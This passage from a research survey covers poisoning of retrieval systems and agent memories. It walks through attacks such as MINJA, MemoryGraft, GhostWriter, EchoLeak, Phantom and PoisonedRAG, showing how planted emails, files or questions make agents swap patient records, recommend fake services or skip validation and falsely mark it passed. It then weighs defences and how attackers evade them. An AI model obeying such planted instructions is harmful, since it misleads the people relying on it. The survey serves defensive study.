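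The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, but the harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. Even that figure may overstate the attack's effect. With Llama 3, the health-record agent took the target action in only 8 to 22% of tests after a successful retrieval, yet 66 to 69% of tests ended in the harmful outcome. This agent handled only 33 to 38% of requests correctly without any attack, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of the harm.

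MINJA needs neither write access to the memory nor a trigger. Its main example is an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from a patient database and keeps one memory shared by all users. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data are now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and stores the question together with its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. Meanwhile, the agent increasingly copies its own earlier records. The memory now holds ordinary-looking questions about A, each followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and may answer with B's data.

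Swapping patients worked for 57% of test queries, and swapping medicines worked for 90%. In a simulated web shop, swapping products worked for 77% with GPT-4 and 99% with GPT-4o. The shopping agent keeps records only of tasks that satisfied the user, but the attacker is the user when the records are planted.

Genuine records can crowd out planted ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' queries, none of which concerned the victim, from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 69% to 31%, though it stayed above 80% for medicines and products. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with six genuine records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient. Compared with an empty memory, the success rate fell from 62% to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama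 3.1. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the rates rose to 38% and 27%, but the attacker was also making four attack queries instead of two.

The retest suggests that MINJA works best against patients, products or topics that the agent has rarely dealt with. It doesn't refute the original, because it covered a single pair of patients, used two to four attack queries where Dong and colleagues used fifteen, and tested an agent that compared questions letter by letter instead of by meaning.

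MemoryGraft plants records of data-analysis tasks that supposedly went well, so that an agent will copy bad steps from them, such as skipping a validation check and marking it as passed. The records arrive in a file that looks like ordinary project documentation. When the agent runs the code in the file, the code builds a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. For 12 ordinary requests, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory. One reason is that the agent combines the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a record only has to rank highly in one of them.

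Srivastava and He write that the agent later imitated the unsafe steps, but they don't report how often. The attacker also supplied all 110 records, so the planted ones were not tested against records from the agent's own experience. If an agent runs code from a stranger's documentation, that code is a more immediate risk than planted records.

### What one email can do

Torres and colleagues object that earlier attackers needed access to the memory or to the agent itself. This criticism is fair for a personal assistant, but less so for an agent shared by a hospital's staff, where any employee could be the attacker. GhostWriter, the attack Torres and colleagues propose, requires only an email. In their example, the email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and uses it when the user next asks to write to that colleague. Across five agents and four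 models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

Yang and colleagues followed planted text through longer sequences of tasks. They inserted it once, in a tool's output during the first task, then had the agent do up to 34 more tasks in office work, travel, banking or chat. They repeated this with five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, and had a stronger model revise the planted text to suit each system.

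| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Behaviour changed in later tasks | Behaviour changed, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

When an attack failed, it was seldom because the planted text hadn't been stored. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but it retrieves short statements about how things are related, and in a case the researchers inspected, those statements left out the planted instruction. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and this step probably discarded some of the planted text.

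These rates are lower than GhostWriter's 60%, probably because they cover every later task, whereas GhostWriter's attacker chooses a request that suits the planted record. When the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations and the tasks came from all four areas, the rates fell further, ranging from 0% of later tasks with Letta to 5.3% with Memora. But each run included multiple later tasks, and at least one went wrong in 45% of Memora's runs.

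### Demonstrations and observed use

All the results so far come from laboratories. The best first-hand evidence of real use comes from Microsoft, whose researchers found "Summarize with AI" buttons that also carry an instruction to remember a company while reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The link opens the user's assistant with the whole request already typed in. The model therefore receives the instruction as the user's own message, and a defence that treats only outside documents as untrusted would let it through.

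Some of the prompts put whole advertisements into the memory. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a company that sells security products. Free software for adding the buttons is marketed as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

Microsoft didn't measure how often these attempts worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

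Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026, describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the service. The post calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The accompanying simulation is a short program with no language model in it, and its attack was bound to succeed because the vulnerable agent repeats any memory it retrieves.

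TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says the attack has been demonstrated on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Forcepoint's post contains no test of any of them. Other researchers have planted entries in Copilot's memory, as in the CoSnitch attack, but that was also a demonstration.

### The delay and the lost source

An ordinary injected instruction acts while the email or page that carried it is still in the session. An instruction saved to the agent's memory can act after that session ends, and sometimes the attack is designed to delay it. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that plants a memory record that does nothing until the user raises a sensitive topic.

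Testing only an agent's immediate reaction to a suspicious email can miss an attack that takes effect in later tasks. When Yang and colleagues revised their planted text for Mem0, its success rate fell from 21% to 10% in the session where the agent first read it, but rose from 8% to 21% in later tasks.

How long the effect lasts depends on the memory's design. In sequences of up to 60 tasks, it weakened over time in four of the five systems. In Letta, it continued to affect around 15% of tasks after more than 30 had passed, probably because Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the prompt.

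By the time someone notices a strange recommendation, the evidence of where it came from may be gone. Microsoft's suggested searches for suspicious links go back at most 30 days, and Faizan's hypothetical attack takes effect after a month. The memory may also store an email's claim, such as "the supplier's new contact is X", as a bare fact, with no sign that a stranger supplied it. This makes it harder to trace an answer to its source and to find everything else the email affected.

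### Removing what grew out of the first record

Suppose an assistant stores a false note that staff have 90 days to claim travel expenses. It later writes a summary of company policies that includes the 90 days, and saves a record of having advised an employee accordingly. Deleting the note leaves two records that still contain the false limit. If $D(r)$ is the set of records derived from record $r$, directly or through other records, a full clean-up has to deal with

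$$\{r\}\cup D(r)$$

Yang and colleagues found such derived records in all five systems. With A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that returned poisoned text included at least one derived record, and this rose to 63% after the researchers revised the text. Several records that agree can also make a planted instruction look like established practice.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what survives deletion, using secrets instead of poisoned records. They gave an agent a private code, let the system write a summary, and deleted the original message. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the code in about two thirds of cases, and it never did so when it had not been given the code. This is unsurprising, because the summary was a word-for-word copy of the records. More worryingly, three small models rebuilt a code in 62 to 99% of cases when only its parts remained,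 in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them.

When the researchers also removed every summary based on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining records, the models never recovered the code. This worked because the system had a complete list of which records went into each summary, which real agent memories often lack. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that condensing records into summaries may destroy the links needed for a clean-up.

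Even with good records, a clean-up has costs and gaps:

- *Forget the Lineage* (2026) treats everything the model was shown while writing a memory as a possible source. This catches hidden influence, but it also erases memories that owe nothing to the deleted text, and the system then has to write new ones. The paper also found that Mem0's delete function copies the old text into a separate history database.
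- *MemTX* (2026) withdraws false beliefs and sets aside the summaries based on them, but it can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. It can't take back every action either. If a false record led the agent to pay a refund, deleting the record won't return the money.
- *memorywire* (2026) compares seven clean-up procedures. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while looking for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction embedded in a genuine record without also losing the genuine part, so a person has to review those.

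Microsoft advises users to look through the assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Clearing the memory also removes records derived from the planted ones, provided they are all in the part that the user can clear, but it deletes everything useful too.

### Controls on what the agent stores

It would be better to keep the record out in the first place. Most of the attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues begin by planting content, but only 4 of its 56 defence papers mainly protect the corpus. One difficulty is that, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the generous storage and retrieval that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison.

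Sunil and colleagues show that a memory filter can fail by rejecting harmless records or by storing poisoned ones. They had a model give each candidate record a trust score, and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent gained no new memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151. Of those, 54 were poisoned, and every one had the highest possible score. A second check at retrieval would have let them all through, because it relied on the same scores.

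Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the incoming questions instead. A prompt describing MINJA's trick of redirecting one patient to another caught 261 of 270 attack queries against the health-record agent, but none against the other two agents. A general warning to look for risks caught 39% of the attacks on the shopping agent and 32% on the question-answering agent. On one of the two health datasets, it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

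Other results are more encouraging. Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what the agent may save with a check on each record it retrieves, and report far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents shifted towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of their responses. Cleaning the memory lowered the rate to 27%, but it was still 37% on the hardest of the three levels. Yang and colleagues note that some of the *MemPoison* records pass a filter because they become harmful only in combination with others, or after a later event.

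Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record of a task it has successfully completed, and ignore records without a valid signature. This check doesn't depend on judging content. It should stop an attacker who writes to the memory directly, as in AgentPoison. It wouldn't stop MINJA, because there the agent produces the false record itself and would sign it.

Faizan suggests asking the user before storing anything risky, such as payment details or a contact that contradicts an existing one. How disruptive this is depends on how often the user is asked. In his simulation, an unconfirmed memory counts as risky if it contains even one word like "support", "contact" or "booking", so an honest note about a hotel booking would be blocked too.

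Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA's main route without any need to judge the content of records. But the agent then couldn't use what it learned from one member of staff to help another, which is the reason for sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could still take over the victim's account. Separate memories also don't protect against a malicious email that the victim's own assistant reads and stores.

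## How the attacks compare and how they fare in realistic systems

The attacks in the earlier sections differ in what the attacker needs, how many questions they affect and how closely the test resembled a system people use. This table compares ten of them.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | What it affects | How long it lasts | Setting of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
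| PoisonedRAG | A few passages per question | The question, at least roughly | That question and rewordings of it | Until someone deletes the passages | Laboratory |
| HijackRAG | A few passages per question | The question, and the retriever's encoders or a stand-in | That question and rewordings of it | Until someone deletes the passages | Laboratory |
| Phantom | One document | A word users will type, and the retriever's parameters | Questions containing the word | Until someone deletes the document | Laboratory, plus a demonstration on ChatRTX |
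| Topic-FlipRAG | Edits to several documents | The topic and likely questions | Questions on the topic | Until someone reverses the edits | Laboratory |
| Clop and Teglia's backdoor | Training data for the retriever, and one document | A topic users will ask about | Questions on the topic | Until the developer replaces the retriever or deletes the document | Laboratory |
| MINJA | Ordinary questions to an agent with a shared memory | A patient, medicine or product others will ask about | Later requests about it | Until someone deletes the records and their copies | Laboratory |
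| WARP | A comment on a public page | Which pages searches keep returning | Questions on the topic | Until the comment disappears (not tested) | Simulation |
| ConfusedPilot | One shared file | The subject of a likely question | Questions on the subject | Until shortly after someone deletes the file | Deployed product |
| Zenity's email | One email | A likely question | That question | While the email stays in the mailbox | Deployed product |
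| EchoLeak | One email | An employee's address and common office subjects | Questions on several subjects | While the email stays in the mailbox (now fixed) | Deployed product |

An attack that affects many questions usually demands more of the attacker. Phantom requires access to the retriever's parameters, and Clop and Teglia's backdoor requires a developer to train on the attacker's data. WARP and EchoLeak are exceptions.

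The attacks on Copilot used ordinary writing. In the table, only Phantom's demonstration on ChatRTX used algorithmically tuned text to change the output of a commercial program. Such cases may be rare because the laboratory systems were simpler than most commercial ones. They typically stored each planted passage whole, ranked passages by their embeddings alone and passed the top few straight to the model.

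### Splitting documents and reranking the results

Most real documents are too long to store as one passage, so a system splits them into pieces called *chunks* and computes an embedding for each. In many systems, the retriever then fetches a larger set of candidates, and a slower model called a *reranker* reads each one together with the question and keeps the best few.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested four attacks on systems with neither step and on systems with both. The attacks were PoisonedRAG; RAG Paradox, which targets systems that show their sources; Joint-GCG, which tunes text to the retriever and the language model together; and their own attack, CRCP, which they built to survive both steps. The ranges cover Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with GPT-4o writing the answers.

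| Attack | Success with neither step | Success with chunks and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 85–88% | 13–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–90% | 15–16% |
| Joint-GCG | 90–94% | 32–36% |
| CRCP | 90–93% | 89–92% |

Splitting a planted document into chunks can separate the text that gets it retrieved from the text meant to change the model's answer. Suppose a planted page opens with the employee's question about travel expenses, then gives general remarks and ends with the false 90-day limit. If the system stores the page whole, the embedding reflects all of its text, and retrieving the page gives the model the false limit. If the system splits the page in two, the first chunk matches the question but lacks the false limit, and the second chunk, which contains the limit, may match too poorly to be retrieved.

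A reranker makes these attacks harder. The retriever computes a passage's embedding from the passage alone, so an attacker can search for tokens that move the embedding closer to those of the targeted questions. A reranker processes the question and passage together and can detect whether the passage answers the question. Tokens that exploit a quirk of the retriever's encoder may therefore leave the reranker's score unchanged or lower it.

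To measure the damage from splitting, Nie and colleagues divided the best score among a document's chunks $c$ by the score of the whole document $D$:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\max_{c}\,s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

With chunks of 128 characters, median retention was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. In the tests, rerankers reliably kept a chunk only when its retention was about 0.70 or higher.

PoisonedRAG's fall from 88% to 13% is hard to explain. Its black-box passages open with the exact question, so the first 128 characters should match the question at least as well as the whole passage does. The original passages also contained only about thirty words besides the question, so they would fit whole into the largest chunks tested, which were 512 characters. A reranker should also favour a passage that answers the question directly, as PoisonedRAG's does. The mechanism is sound, but the result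 needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The tables also don't separate the effect of splitting from that of reranking.

CRCP regains the lost success by making each chunk work on its own and by testing the wording against a reranker and many ways of splitting the text. The attacker needs a public reranker similar to the target's, or a way to see the target's scores. When Nie and colleagues left the reranker out of the tuning, success with GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 56%, and it was 14% when they tuned only for retrieval. Very small chunks gave some protection even against the full attack, which succeeded 70 to 86% of the time with 128-character chunks.

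An attacker can also prepare for splitting without any tuning, as the EchoLeak team did by repeating their instructions throughout the email.

### Combining keyword and embedding search

Embedding search can miss exact names and product codes, so many systems combine it with keyword search. The usual keyword formula, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this *hybrid search* also keeps out planted text. The combined score was

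$$\text{score}(q,p)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,p)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,p)$$

where $\hat v$ is the embedding score and $\hat b$ the keyword score, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha=0.5$ and a planted passage tuned until its embedding score is 1.0. If it shares few words with the question and has a keyword score of 0.1, its combined score is 0.55. A genuine passage with 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.75 and ranks higher. Tuning against the encoder raises only $\hat v$.

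Thornton's attack uses two documents. One is mostly harmless and links an ordinary subject to the attack, and the other contains the harmful instructions. An attempt counted as a full success only if the system retrieved both documents for the intended question and returned them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions. The corpus was 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security.

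| Attack and search method | Both documents retrieved | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, embeddings only (50 attempts) | 38% | 6% |
| Original attack, hybrid search (50 attempts) | 0% | 0% |
| Attack tuned for both kinds of search, hybrid search (25 attempts) | 100% | 20–44% |

Hybrid search stopped the original attack completely. Thornton says the adapted attack only partly gets around hybrid search, comparing its 20 to 44% with the original's 38%. But the 38% counts only retrieval. On either measure, the adapted attack did better against hybrid search than the original did against embeddings. The adapted attack's task was easier in one respect, because Thornton ran it on a sample of 2,000 posts.

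Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight ($\alpha\le0.5$). All three tested weights worked equally well against the original attack. The adapted attack did best when keywords had the most weight, succeeding 44% of the time at $\alpha=0.3$ and 20% at $\alpha=0.7$. These results give no reason to prefer a heavy keyword weight for security.

Attackers may be able to get a document retrieved by hybrid search just by copying the question into it, without any tuning. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five documents per query, each containing the whole query and an injected instruction. They used two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents and 300 queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents and 323 queries). Their hybrid search combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis,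 an older embedding method.

At least one of the five planted documents reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 91% of NFCorpus queries. A single planted document did almost as well, at 100% and 89%. When retrieval used only a modern neural embedding model, the five documents reached the top ten for 100% and 99% of queries.

The attacker doesn't need the whole question either. Sung and colleagues tested 162 longer SciFact queries, giving the attacker two randomly chosen words from each, about a fifth of the query's significant words. A planted document reached the hybrid top ten 40% of the time with two words and 90% of the time with four.

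The study tested only retrieval, so its results don't show how many answers would have changed. Searches often still returned genuine evidence alongside the planted text. Hybrid search returned at least one relevant document for 66% of SciFact queries before the attack and 55% afterwards.

The two studies suggest that hybrid search blocks text tuned only for an encoder but not text that repeats the user's words. PoisonedRAG's black-box passages repeat the whole question, so hybrid search probably won't stop them. Adding keywords to Thornton's documents failed in all 25 configurations, which is evidence against this, but the keywords made up at most 15% of each document and both documents had to reach the top five.

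### The same attack in different collections

Thornton also ran the attack on FEVER, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reports 0% success in 25 attempts. The system retrieved both planted documents every time, but every attempt failed the stealth requirement because the system also returned them for 92 to 100% of the harmless questions. An encyclopedia has few articles about bypassing a login system, so planted documents on that subject have little competition for any question close to it. An operator might notice them sooner, but an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed still gets the text to the model.

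In a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security company, three attacks written for other collections never appeared in the results, while three tuned with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second. Thornton concludes that attacks don't transfer between collections, but the embedding model changed along with the collection, and three attempts are too few to separate the two effects.

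Redundant sources don't always protect against poisoning. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) tested an attack that spreads one false claim over five documents, each of which looks harmless by itself. The tests covered 108 configurations, varying the retriever, the number of retrieved passages, the databases and the model. Retrieving more passages or poisoning a second database made it more likely that several planted passages would reach the model together. Retrieving more text usually dilutes an attack that relies on a single planted passage, but it could strengthen this one. Stronger retrievers and clean databases reduced the effect.

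### Thirteen attacks on one system

Most papers choose their own questions, models and defences. For their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks on the same system, which used Contriever to retrieve five passages and GPT-4o-mini to generate answers. They used five question sets, made two more versions of each by adding correct passages to the corpus, and tested seven defences.

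The table gives success rates on Natural Questions. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately, and AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge. TrustRAG first removes suspicious clusters of passages, then has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

| Attack | No defence | 5 correct passages added per question | 30 added | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
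|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% | 31% | 58% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% | 26% | 69% | 4% |
| Injected instruction | 94% | 16% | 8% | 28% | 42% | 3% |
| Instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% | 53% | 8% | 1% |
| AgentPoison, adapted to cause refusals | 99% | 5% | 3% | 49% | 8% | 2% |

Adding correct passages lowered the attacks' success more than most of the defences did. But the researchers began each added passage with the user's exact question, which is the method PoisonedRAG uses to make its passages rank high. The result shows that correct passages protect a system when they rank as well as the planted ones. Genuine documents rarely begin with the user's question, so adding ordinary documents would probably help less. CorruptRAG withstood the added passages best, as expected, since its planted passages describe the correct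 answer as outdated.

TrustRAG had the lowest attack success rates but often removed genuine passages along with the malicious ones. On HotpotQA with 30 added passages per question, its filter discarded 94 to 100% of the genuine passages it received. Accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an unattacked system in most settings. When the filter removes everything, the model must answer from memory, which can work for trivia but not for questions about something like a company's expense deadline.

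The simpler defences, which filter out improbable text and unusually long embeddings, changed no attack's success rate on Natural Questions by more than four percentage points.

Some features of realistic systems weakened the attacks without being designed as defences. FLARE, a system that retrieves only when the model's confidence in its answer is low, reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 11% and that of the injected instruction from 94% to 4%. The benefit should be smaller for questions about private or recent information, because FLARE would retrieve more often for them.

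The attacks also succeeded less often in conversation. The researchers spread each question over five turns and had a model rewrite the last turn before searching. The success rate fell to 44% for PoisonedRAG and 17% for the injected instruction, partly because the rewritten question matched the planted passages less well.

### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions in its original paper but 62% in RAG Security Bench, even though Zhang and colleagues used the original code. The gap was partly due to the model that wrote the planted text. When GPT-4.1 wrote it instead of GPT-4o-mini, success against the same answering model rose to 84%. An attack can therefore look weak because its testers used a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that writing the texts and running this attack cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and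 $96 with GPT-4.1.

A detail of the retriever can matter even more. In the same benchmark, Phantom succeeded 0% of the time when the retriever used cosine similarity and 97% of the time when it used the inner product. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$a\cdot b=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta$$

An attacker can raise the inner product by making the passage's embedding longer or by turning it towards the question's embedding. Cosine similarity is $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, so extra length doesn't raise it. Phantom looks useless in one of the two results and nearly unstoppable in the other, so either result alone would mislead a reader.

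The same answers can produce different results under different scoring rules. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the saved answers in two ways. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's chosen words, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed them, with nine uncertain. With TrustRAG, 60 answers again contained the words, which suggests that the defence had no effect, but the model judged that only 11 endorsed them.

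In 20 of those answers, the attacker's words appeared only after TrustRAG was switched on. Dahal and Xiong read these 20 and found that 14 mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. On Natural Questions, the ranking of two defences depended on the scoring rule. TrustRAG left 46 answers containing the attacker's words, against 42 for a keyword method based on RobustRAG, but the judge counted 7 endorsements for TrustRAG and 20 for the keyword method.

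Thornton's comparison of five models, each given the planted documents in 15 scenarios, has the same problem. By a rule based on matching text, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.3 in 47% of scenarios and against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60%. The ranking reversed when a judge model looked for unsafe content, which it found in 33% of GPT-5.3's answers and 7% of Claude's.

Some published attack success rates include responses that also contain the correct answer. In Nie and colleagues' simpler system, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88.2% of Natural Questions with GPT-4o, while 32.6% of the responses contained the correct answer. The two figures add up to 120.8%, so at least a fifth of the responses must have been counted in both.

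Refusal attacks carry a similar risk, because a system may refuse for reasons unrelated to the attack. In RAG Security Bench's conversation test, the system retrieved none of the AgentPoison passages, so the planted text cannot have caused any of the refusals, yet the attack's recorded success rate was 29 to 72%, depending on the model.

Xu and colleagues point out that PoisonedRAG's success rate, Topic-FlipRAG's average shift in stance and RobustRAG's certified accuracy have no common scale, because the first counts false answers, the second measures changes in opinion and the third counts answers guaranteed to be correct.

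Defences are also hard to compare. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations. At least eight used planted text containing the exact question, which a filter can learn to spot, and 12 did not report a false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would actually use.

The safest comparisons come from one team running both attacks on one system, as in the single-passage tests of PoisonedRAG and its successors.

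### Where attacks and defences fail to meet

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 papers published up to April 2026 and sorts them by where the attacker or defender first acts.

| Point of first action | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| The model's reading of the retrieved text | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private information | 16 | 19 |

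Experts chose 132 of these papers from 552 that met the survey's criteria, so the exact numbers partly reflect their choices. But the gap between 42 attacks and 4 corpus defences is probably too wide to be explained by selection alone. Defences that act later in the process, such as RobustRAG, can also limit the effect of a planted passage after the system has retrieved it. Still, few researchers have worked on checking documents before the system indexes them, or on tracing a bad answer back to the passage that caused it. Two of the four corpus defences check where text came from, and the other two trace answers back.

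The imbalance is sharper for attacks that don't depend on knowing the question or record in advance. They make up 31 of the 64 attacks, but only two of the 56 defences address them. Both mainly protect private data, one by replacing the corpus with a synthetic version and the other by limiting what someone can piece together over a series of questions. Neither is mainly meant to stop a document like Phantom's, which is triggered by a particular word, or a set of edits that biases answers on a whole topic.

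This classification depends partly on how researchers tested their defences. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't depend on whether the attacker knew the question, but its tests used fixed sets, so it counts among the other 54. But it protected only weakly against FlippedRAG's one-sided documents, which suggests that the classification doesn't fully explain the gap.

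## Detecting a hijack from the passages and the model's response

Most published detectors examine the passages retrieved for one question, or what the model does with them. Unlike RobustRAG, a detector has to classify each case as hijacked or clean. Its *detection rate* is the share of hijacks it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean cases it flags. Loosening the alarm threshold usually raises both rates.

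### Perplexity

If a language model gives token $x_i$ the probability $P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If a language model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lowering just one of those probabilities to 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity to 47. A detector flags passages whose perplexity is above a threshold, and needs only a small public model to score them.

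This works on gibberish if the threshold is right. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored 1,000 clean texts from each of three collections and set the threshold above the highest score. The detector missed every black-box PoisonedRAG passage in all three. When they lowered the threshold so that 10% of the clean texts exceeded it, the detector still missed all the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, 46% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO.

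The threshold also depends heavily on the collection. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the highest score among 1,000 clean texts as its threshold and tested it on Phantom's passages, which contain algorithmically tuned strings. The threshold caught all of the passages on HotpotQA and none on Natural Questions, probably because a single garbled document among the 1,000 can push the threshold above the score of even very strange planted text.

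Kumar and Sahaym found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77 on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But at a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean passages, it caught none of the planted ones.

Kumar and Sahaym also tested RAGuard, a filter that compares the perplexity of different parts of a passage and measures the passage's similarity to the question. It missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages. When they deleted only the copied question from the start of each passage, RAGuard missed 76%, although the system still retrieved 93% of the passages. Much of RAGuard's success therefore depended on the copied question, which an attacker can leave out.

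### GuardRAG: passages that resemble each other too closely

Planted passages may each read normally but resemble one another more than genuine passages do. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to filter passages before they reach the language model. It needs an embedding model but no access to the language model's internals.

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-copies. It then measures the distance from each passage's embedding to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest jump. The middle of that jump becomes the threshold for joining passages into clusters. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted passages say "World's Best Defender", while a genuine one says "World's Best Goalkeeper". The sorted distances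 are

$$0.319,\ 0.319,\ 0.324,\ 0.338,\ 0.362,\ 0.611,\ 0.612,\ 0.735,\ 0.800,\ 0.951$$

The largest jump is from 0.362 to 0.611, so the threshold is about 0.486. The five planted passages form one cluster and the other five stay separate. GuardRAG then scores each cluster of at least three passages. For a cluster of $n$ passages with average embedding $\mu$ and average distance $\sigma$ from it, the score is

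$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(n+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $q$ is the question's embedding and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A cluster scores high if it is large, tight and close to the question. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring one, which here leaves the genuine passage about the goalkeeper, and the model answers correctly.

GuardRAG uses the score only to rank clusters, so if any cluster has three or more passages, it removes a cluster even when that cluster's score is low. When a question asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, nine of the ten passages formed a single cluster. GuardRAG removed all nine, five that gave the wrong county and four that gave the right one, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory.

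The researchers tested 100 questions from each of the three usual question sets, with five planted passages per question. GuardRAG removed 95 to 100% of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages that the system retrieved, and 87 to 99% of the white-box ones. It wrongly removed 1 to 10% of the clean passages. With GPT-4o, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 23–40% to 0–8%. A query took 7.7 seconds in total, compared with 12.0 for RobustRAG on the same machine.

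GuardRAG performed worse when clean passages agreed with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean set of results, the filter removed 36% of the clean text, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

GuardRAG was also tested against attackers who knew about it. One attacker split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different meanings, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. Since it removes only one cluster per question, the two groups must nearly always have merged into one, so we can't tell from this test how it would handle passages whose meanings really are far apart. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence.

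### TRIS: three different checks

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters on the grounds that an attacker will find it harder to satisfy all of them at once. The system retrieves fifty passages, and the filters work as follows:

- The clustering filter embeds the passages again with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest.
- The wording filter compares the question with the first twenty tokens of each passage and drops passages that overlap too much.
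- The consistency filter has a language model answer from memory, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a real change. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The wording filter measures how many of a question's pairs of neighbouring words appear in a passage. The question "How long do staff have to claim travel expenses?" has eight such pairs. A planted passage that opens with the whole question repeats all eight, so its overlap is 1, above the filter's threshold of 0.8. A genuine travel policy might repeat only "travel expenses", an overlap of 0.125.

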